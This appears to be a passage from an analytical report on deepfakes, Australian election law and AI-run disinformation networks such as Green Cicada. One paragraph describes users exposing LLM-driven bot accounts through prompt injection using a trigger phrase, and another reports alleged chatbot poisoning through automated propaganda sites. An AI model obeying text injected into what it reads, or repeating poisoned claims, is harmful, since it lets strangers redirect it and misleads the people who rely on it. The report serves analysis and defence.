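Some experimental evidence supports teaching people about deepfakes. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), as Roth and Gotsis recount, gave a third of their participants a text about deepfakes, a third a game that involved identifying them, and the rest neither. Everyone then saw one of two political deepfakes. Both the text and the game made participants find the fakes less credible and made them more interested in learning about the subject. But if participants saw only fakes at the end, the experiment cannot distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. A lesson that made people doubt every video would produce the same fall in credibility, and would also make it easier for dishonest politicians to dismiss real videos as fake, the "liar's dividend".

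Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend human rights, argues that fakes are now too sophisticated to expect ordinary people to spot them. This objection largely doesn't apply to Smith and Mansted's advice to check who published a video, because people can do that without being able to recognise a fake. But they need publishers they can rightly trust, so support for news organisations may matter more than lessons in examining pictures.

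### Authentication

Governments and companies could mark what is genuine instead of trying to find every fake. Smith and Mansted compared deepfakes with photocopiers, which gave forgers new opportunities. Institutions responded with simulated watermarks, polymer banknotes, and rules that let a trusted third party, such as a justice of the peace, certify a copy. Smith and Mansted's deepfake report repeated the 2018 paper's prediction that digital certification would improve over time, but they expected this to reduce the danger only "in part". They wanted governments to set common standards and encourage everyone to use them.

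Content credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are the closest thing to what they had in mind. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it has been changed, and software can check whether anyone has tampered with the record. But a screenshot of a genuine photograph does not carry the original's record. Until most genuine material keeps its credentials all the way to the viewer, their absence is poor evidence of forgery. Even with a valid record, a real recording can mislead if someone gives it a false caption.

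Much recent regulation requires marks on artificial content instead. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to make AI-generated material detectable by machines, and requires users who create deepfakes to disclose them, with an exception for personal, non-professional use. One method of marking is an invisible watermark, a pattern embedded in the image or sound. Roth and Gotsis report that watermarks have become harder to erase or forge, but a motivated person can still degrade them. A foreign intelligence service can also choose software that adds none. A newsroom or government that marks its genuine content, by contrast, has good reason to keep the mark intact because it wants people to believe that content.

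Authentication can also reduce privacy. Chesney and Citron predicted in 2019 that companies would sell "immutable life logs", which could prove where a deepfake's victim had really been and what they had said. A politician who kept one would be better protected against forgery, but would also accumulate the sort of personal data that Mansted wanted to keep away from foreign spies.

Voluntary promises have been hard to assess. In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to work on preventing and detecting deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A year later the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that the companies had followed through inconsistently and reported vaguely, with no independent verification.

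### Firebreaks and the New South Wales ban

Smith and Mansted proposed "firebreaks", such as a media blackout in the hours before an election, for cases where neither detection nor authentication would be fast enough. They did not mention that Australia already had a similar restriction. Since 1942 the law has limited election broadcasting just before polling day, partly to stop last-minute falsehoods that nobody has time to answer. It at first covered almost any broadcast comment on the campaign, and it now bans political advertisements on radio and television for the last two days.

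Maley writes that people now generally see this blackout as an anachronism. Many Australians vote before it begins, and it does not cover social media or print. A parliamentary committee recommended abolishing it if the government introduced laws on truth in political advertising. A 2024 bill would have done both, but it lapsed without debate before the 2025 election. Extending the blackout to social media would close one gap, but it would also block accurate corrections and still come too late for early voters.

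In March 2026 New South Wales (NSW), Australia's most populous state, banned certain electoral material during elections, from the issue of the writ, which formally starts the election, until 6 pm on polling day. The law created two offences, both limited to material that AI has substantially generated or significantly altered.

| | Simulated people (section 189A) | Realistic scenes (section 189B) |
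|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Showing a real person doing something they did not do | Showing an invented person, event or place that a reasonable person would think real |
| Does a label make it lawful? | No | Yes |
| Does the written consent of the person shown make it lawful? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for an individual | A$6,600, six months in prison, or both | A$2,200, six months in prison, or both |
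| Maximum penalty for an organisation | A$33,000 | A$11,000 |

Cartoons and animated drawings are exempt. There is also a defence for people who had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law.

Most of the parliamentary debate was about the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court has found in the Australian Constitution. A law that burdens political communication is invalid unless it has a legitimate purpose and is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to achieving it. In 2013 the court struck down an NSW ban on political donations from anyone except individual enrolled voters, because the ban was broad and not obviously directed at corruption. The opposition argued that the deepfake offences would also breach the freedom, and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government rejected the proposal,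 saying the law was already narrow enough to allow satire, parody and robust debate.

The first offence looks vulnerable to this challenge. Unlike the 2024 federal bill, it does not require the material to be misleading. It appears to cover even a clearly labelled parody with a realistic face, so it could catch a lot of harmless content. Roth and Gotsis report that Walker and colleagues (2025) classified 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election and found that 78.3 per cent were not meant to deceive. These relied on humour, cultural references or emotional appeal. The second offence is easier to defend because a label is enough to comply with it.

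Of the 26 American states with laws on political deepfakes, 24 require disclosure labels, while Minnesota and Texas ban publication for a set period before an election. X challenged the Minnesota ban in April 2025, and the court had not decided the case a year later.

Even if the NSW law survives, it will be difficult to use against the adversaries who worried Mansted. A fine can deter a local candidate or campaign worker, but a foreign intelligence officer has little reason to fear an Australian court. Removing the fake would matter more than punishing its maker, but Australia's online safety regulator can order the removal only of sexually explicit deepfakes and some kinds of abuse. Platforms decide whether to remove most other political deepfakes. The state election due in 2027 will be the NSW law's first major test.

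### Who decides what is true?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, raised the free-speech objection in July 2023. He led the Australian government's panel of global cyber security advisers and sat on CyberCX's advisory board. Martin wanted ways to show that someone had altered an image, but asked how a government could verify information without creating "a sort of 'committee of public safety'". In CyberCX's *Dangers in 'deep fake' battle, says Ciaran Martin* (2023), he said of possible bans, "I can see ways this could become authoritarian", though he did not think this was a reason to do nothing.

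A federal proposal would have let the Australian Communications and Media Authority fine platforms millions of dollars if they failed to deal effectively with misinformation and disinformation. Technology companies, legal experts and the conservative opposition warned of censorship. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, answered that the regulator would work with the industry on a voluntary code and enforce it only if self-regulation failed. Collins, writing on a University of New South Wales human rights website, describes the criticism that the bill encouraged platforms to remove too much. A company that could be fined heavily for leaving up a falsehood, but not for deleting a legitimate opinion, will tend to delete when in doubt. The government abandoned the bill in November 2024 because it could not pass the Senate, which left the voluntary code without legal force.

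Rosenbach and Mansted had anticipated part of this objection in 2018. Labelling bots, they wrote, "does not silence speech or censor content", because people can still read the post and judge it for themselves. This is a good answer when the label only identifies a bot or a paid advertisement, because nobody has to rule on whether the message is true. It is less reassuring when the label is wrong, since a person marked as a foreign bot loses credibility and, under their proposal, other users could block the account. They expected AI to make bots harder to identify, which increases that risk. Their answer also does not address their request that platforms change their algorithms, because showing a post to hardly anyone restricts speech almost as much as removing it.

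Mansted's later work does more to address Martin's concern about who decides. *The Domestic Security Grey Zone* (Mansted 2021) proposed an independent Sovereignty Commissioner who would publish information about foreign influence, the people behind it and their methods. An online portal, ideally under the commissioner's office rather than a security agency, would help organisations assess the risks. Mansted wanted most of the response to come from civil society, businesses and other institutions, and asked for more independent foreign-language journalism, help for regions losing their local news, and fewer obstacles to reporting on national security. The commissioner would explain where influence came from and leave others to decide how to respond, but would still have considerable power in choosing which cases to publicise.

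## Generative AI in use, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year after Mansted proposed her Sovereignty Commissioner, letting anyone with a browser generate fluent political text for free. In August 2024 CyberCX, where Mansted led the intelligence team, exposed a network of at least 5,000 inauthentic accounts on X, which it named Green Cicada and which an LLM appeared to be running. Mansted was one of two CyberCX executives who commented publicly on the company's findings.

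### The Green Cicada network

In May 2024, CyberCX's researchers discovered the network when a fault caused a cluster of X accounts to begin posting the same AI-generated response. The simultaneous, identical failures pointed to a single system behind the accounts. Most of the network's 5,000 accounts were dormant, but activity rose sharply in July, and the operators were gradually fixing their errors.

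Some X users exposed suspected members of the network by prompt injection, hiding an instruction to an LLM in ordinary text. D'Souza (2024), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes replies containing phrases such as "I leave it to your discretion", which drew a stock answer identifying the account as an AI. This works because an LLM cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. D'Souza writes that the accounts first appeared in July, but two of his examples dated from June 2023. The accounts' profile photographs were easy to trace to Russian websites, although image generators had been producing untraceable faces for years.

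According to CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024), the system's purpose was at least partly to "launder" divisive political material. It took real people's posts, had the LLM reword them, and published the results from fake accounts as new posts or replies. The accounts also amplified genuine divisive posts by engaging with them. Rewording real posts means the operator doesn't need to know which issues currently anger Australians. It also defeats the simplest test for coordinated accounts, a search for identical text.

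Most of the material was about American politics, including criticism of and support for Kamala Harris, then vice president. The Australian topics included nuclear energy, immigration and alleged corruption in the CFMEU, a construction union.

CyberCX thought that one person might have developed the system and that it might run on high-end consumer hardware. The writer's own rough calculation makes this credible. If all 5,000 accounts posted ten times a day, the system would write 50,000 posts a day. At 70 tokens each, enough for 280 characters, that is 3.5 million tokens a day, or about 40 a second. A single expensive gaming graphics card can run a small language model faster than that. Getting thousands of accounts past X's defences was probably harder than writing their posts.

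CyberCX attached a different degree of confidence to each of its judgements.

| Judgement | CyberCX's wording | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM-based system controls the accounts | "almost certainly" | The shared malfunction |
| The network is still in development | "likely" | The system's apparent design and patterns in its garbled output |
| The system has a connection with China | "strongly associated" | Probable use of a Chinese-language LLM, links to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, and resemblance to earlier Chinese operations |
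| The operators are preparing for the 2024 US election | "plausible" | Rising activity and a focus on American politics |
| One person developed the system | "possible" | The small amount of human oversight it needs |

None of this shows that the Chinese state directed the network. HR Career's *disinfo network exposed* describes the suspected developer as an employee of a Beijing AI company who had studied at Tsinghua, a university with connections to the Chinese military and intelligence services. But Tsinghua is also one of China's leading universities for AI, so many of the country's AI engineers have some link to it. Attribution is harder still if one engineer with a good computer could build the network, because it might then be a private experiment or a contractor's sales demonstration.

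The Australian news site Crikey later reported that some accounts had leaked text that included the words "I must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government", which Crikey took to be part of the operators' instructions. The text reads more like a Chinese chatbot declining a request, an answer it might give to any customer.

Other accusations at the time rested on even less evidence. On 19 August 2024, days after CyberCX's announcement, at least 37 accounts were active in an apparent bot campaign, and headlines across Australia led people to think a foreign state might be responsible. Elise Thomas, writing on Lawfare that October, called those headlines unsubstantiated. She argued that investigators usually cannot trace such campaigns to a particular government.

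CyberCX judged that Green Cicada was "unlikely to be effective for malign political influence in its current state". The persuasion experiments give some reason to agree, since the AI systems in them persuaded people through long, fact-filled replies in conversation, whereas a reworded tweet is short and contains few facts. In a press release the next day, however, CyberCX (2024) quoted its chief strategy officer, Alastair MacGibbon, as saying "Make no mistake, this is a weapon that could be used to harm" democracy. The two statements are compatible, because MacGibbon was talking about what the network could do, but they leave very different impressions. CyberCX had a commercial interest in the more alarming one, since it sells security services and was advising every organisation to prepare for malicious AI, so its graded findings deserve more weight than the quotations.

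### Mansted's reading and the new advice

In the press release, dated 14 August 2024, Mansted described the network as part of a wider pattern. She said Chinese operations had historically promoted the Communist Party's ideology but had begun to "mimic the Russian style of deepening polarisation" by amplifying divisive views from several sides. HR Career, in an undated article written before the US election, also quotes her as saying the network was "trying to deepen division and polarisation".

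Other researchers had seen similar behaviour. In July 2023 ASPI reported in The Strategist that a network it judged likely to belong to a Chinese Communist Party campaign was amplifying division over Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), described accounts posting about police brutality, gun violence, homelessness and other divisive issues in the United States. DFRLab had seen some of these themes before in Spamouflage, an older Chinese spam operation, so the change had been gradual.

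Mansted's word "pivot" may also be too strong. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), published on the day of the US election, describes a different Chinese bot network that amplified Russian disinformation about the vote. It also promoted a scholar's defence of China's claims in the South China Sea and a deepfake of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, taking drugs. The network's operators had begun to sow division while still pursuing their older aims.

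Mansted also said that generative AI was making large-scale malicious activity "more accessible to an increasingly wide range of threat actors". Some of the best evidence for this comes from people who seem to have no political aim. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) describes Facebook pages, managed from Vietnam, that began in mid-2025 as imitation fan pages for athletes, with names like "Swimming Secrets". They mixed sports news with falsehoods, including invented comments by right-wing politicians, and promoted AI-generated articles on websites built to make money, for which Australian politics was a profitable subject.

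Her third complaint concerned "gaps in X's willingness and ability to detect and respond to disinformation". Apostol (2024) gives the details in *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign*. X had acted against some Green Cicada accounts but left others that were openly linked to them, and CyberCX observed that the company had reversed Twitter's earlier efforts to detect, label or ban inauthentic accounts. These gaps matter more as the fakes improve. CyberCX expected a mature version of the system to be extremely difficult for anyone except X to detect, because outsiders cannot see X's login records and other private data.

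CyberCX advised all organisations to add malicious generative AI to their threat models, the lists of attackers and methods they prepare for. It also urged technology companies to take "proactive steps" to stop people exploiting their platforms. Mansted had earlier proposed mostly government action, such as threatening retaliation, funding journalism or setting standards for genuine recordings. Her earlier proposals were also more specific than the vague "proactive steps". In 2018, for example, she and Rosenbach wanted platforms to label foreign bots and let users block them. An updated threat model can help staff at an ordinary business expect a cloned voice on the phone or a flood of fake comments about a product, but it doesn't help voters who encounter disinformation on X.

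Exposing the network was close to what Mansted had long advocated. CyberCX said it published its findings mainly to reveal Green Cicada before the network did harm, and, according to HR Career, the company shared them with government agencies. The 2018 paper had recommended that private intelligence firms contribute to an early-warning system in much this way.

CyberCX (2026), by then part of the consulting firm Accenture, drew on more than a hundred serious incidents from 2025. For the first time, it saw attackers use generative AI to write custom commands and malware, but it thought employees who upload sensitive material to public AI tools could be the more immediate risk. Such a sample would rarely include influence operations, because companies call in incident responders for break-ins and lost data.

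### The network's return

In their later accounts of Green Cicada, Crikey and ASPI do not mention the predicted interference in the 2024 US election. This is only weak evidence that no interference occurred, because outsiders had found the network through mistakes that its operators were correcting.

In February 2026, Murray, Linvill and Warren, who work with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub in the United States, reported in *A New Brood* that Green Cicada had returned. They studied accounts on X that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and posted AI-generated commentary. From the coordination of the messages and the structure of the text, they judged it "very likely" that the network came from China and used an LLM.

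It was much smaller than the original, with 27 supposedly Australian accounts, 62 American and 41 Filipino. Crikey reported that all the Australian accounts had been stolen from real people. One belonged to a self-described anarcho-communist who posted about life in Ballarat, a city in Victoria. In November 2025 it suddenly began sharing Filipino-language posts that accused President Marcos of corruption, as accounts in the other two groups were doing. Other Australian accounts compared food, fitness and daily life in Australia and China, always in China's favour.

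The operators still made mistakes. One account publicly asked for a news event to write a tweet about. Another invited people to an American farmers' market with a picture watermarked by China's state broadcaster. X had also begun to show where accounts connect from, and for eight of them this pointed directly to China. That is firmer evidence of location than anything CyberCX had published in its main findings, though Clemson's researchers couldn't prove that the Chinese government was in charge either.

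The connection to the 2024 network is less certain than the word "return" suggests. The researchers based it on similar phrasing, word counts, hashtags and network structure. Two unrelated groups that gave similar instructions to the same LLM might produce posts of similar length and wording, so the network structure is better evidence of a connection.

Stealing accounts gave the operators an existing history and audience. Several of the stolen accounts had between 3,000 and 68,000 followers. Even so, the accounts received little engagement.

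ASPI's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) reports that X suspended the network after Crikey asked about it. This partly supports Mansted's complaint, since X could act quickly but did so only after journalists had the story. In the same digest, ASPI analyst Fergus Ryan praised Clemson's work but thought the operation was small. Google had removed more than 10,000 YouTube channels linked to China in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Ryan also objected that X executives had spoken of interference by millions of accounts without publishing a method or any data that outsiders could check.

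### State operations in 2026

Other networks also moved from thousands of crude accounts to a few plausible ones. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarises a study by the American company Two Six Technologies, which followed pro-China and pro-Russia accounts over three years. Each side kept between about 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts, but these posted less often, used more images and languages, and sometimes took over older profiles. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, calls the change in online disinformation "a fundamental transformation". The forecasts of 2018 and 2019 had stressed volume and low cost, but these operators seem to have used at least some of the savings to make their accounts look human.

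AI companies can see what operators ask chatbots to do, which researchers studying X cannot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to write posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They were probably a social media team at a private technology company in China, working for provincial governments. They had uploaded a report on their own strategy, including how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect. This is much stronger evidence of state involvement than CyberCX had for Green Cicada, and it shows how a government can be the customer without running the accounts itself.

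Most of the operators' efforts had little real impact, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Data Centers, Trump Tariff Criticism"... Evidence Emerges of China Using ChatGPT*. They included cartoons of Donald Trump, one of which showed him sawing off the ladder he was standing on. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as groundless. In another Chinese operation that OpenAI disrupted, the only replies often came from the network's own accounts. Part of that network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned it from ChatGPT.

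AI has not replaced human operators either. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user connected with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to polish his work reports. *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sides with Chinese dissidents abroad, says those reports described 300 operators in a single province using thousands of fake accounts against such dissidents. A state with plenty of staff may prefer to give them better tools. However, OpenAI's evidence covers only people who use its products, so it would not include an operator who runs a Chinese model on private hardware, as Green Cicada's operator may have done.

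In August 2026 X announced a far larger discovery of 200,000 Chinese bots, about 200 of which posted against building AI data centres in the United States, according to Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). News Radio 94.3 WSC's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) adds that the operation used AI. X said that the 200 accounts could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy".

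That is one account in a thousand. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that many Americans already had the same fears. OpenAI and X's corporate group both need data centres, so they benefit if opposition to data centres looks foreign. The bots may well be real, but an operation's effect is hardest to measure when it amplifies a view that is already popular, and the accusation can itself discredit people who hold that view sincerely.

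### The 2025 Australian election

Australia voted on 3 May 2025, in what UTS (2025) called the country's first election since the release of generative AI. The Nightly's *Bots influencing discussion on social media with AI images, emotionally manipulative language* reported an analysis which found that almost one in five of the X accounts it examined were fake. That share gives little indication of how many voters read them. Jeff Pope, the acting electoral commissioner, warned of disinformation campaigns but also noted that there had been very few actual AI incidents in 2024, when about half the world's population had elections.

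Lavoipierre and Workman (2025), in *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election*, reported analysts' allegations that the pro-Russian website Pravda Australia was trying to "poison" chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini with propaganda. It was one of roughly 180 largely automated sites. Chatbots learn from text on the web, and many also search it before they answer, so a claim that appears on enough pages may reach people who have never heard of Pravda. Such a site hardly needs human readers, whereas most influence operations are limited by the difficulty of attracting attention. The alleged tactic resembles the data poisoning that Rosenbach and Mansted warned about in 2019, although they were thinking of systems that rank news or approve loans. The allegation concerns what the site's operators intended and doesn't establish how often chatbots repeated their claims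 to Australian voters.

Maley concludes that disinformation had no significant effect on the outcome. This is easy to believe because Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so a small shift in votes would not have changed the government. Maley also argues that the damage disinformation can do depends partly on how transparent the electoral process is and how much the public trusts the body that runs it. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so lies meant to keep people at home are less useful there. Disinformation would have a better chance of changing the result of a close election in a country with voluntary voting.

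*Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (Biddle, Chernyk and colleagues, 2025) examines public confidence in the electoral process, which people can doubt even when the right candidate wins. The ANU study used two waves of a nationally representative survey that followed nearly 5,000 adults. Following the same people helps researchers distinguish changes in a person's confidence from existing differences between trusting and distrustful people. Exposure to false content is harder to measure this way, because respondents can report only what they noticed. They would not count a deepfake they believed, and might count a genuine video if they were suspicious of everything.
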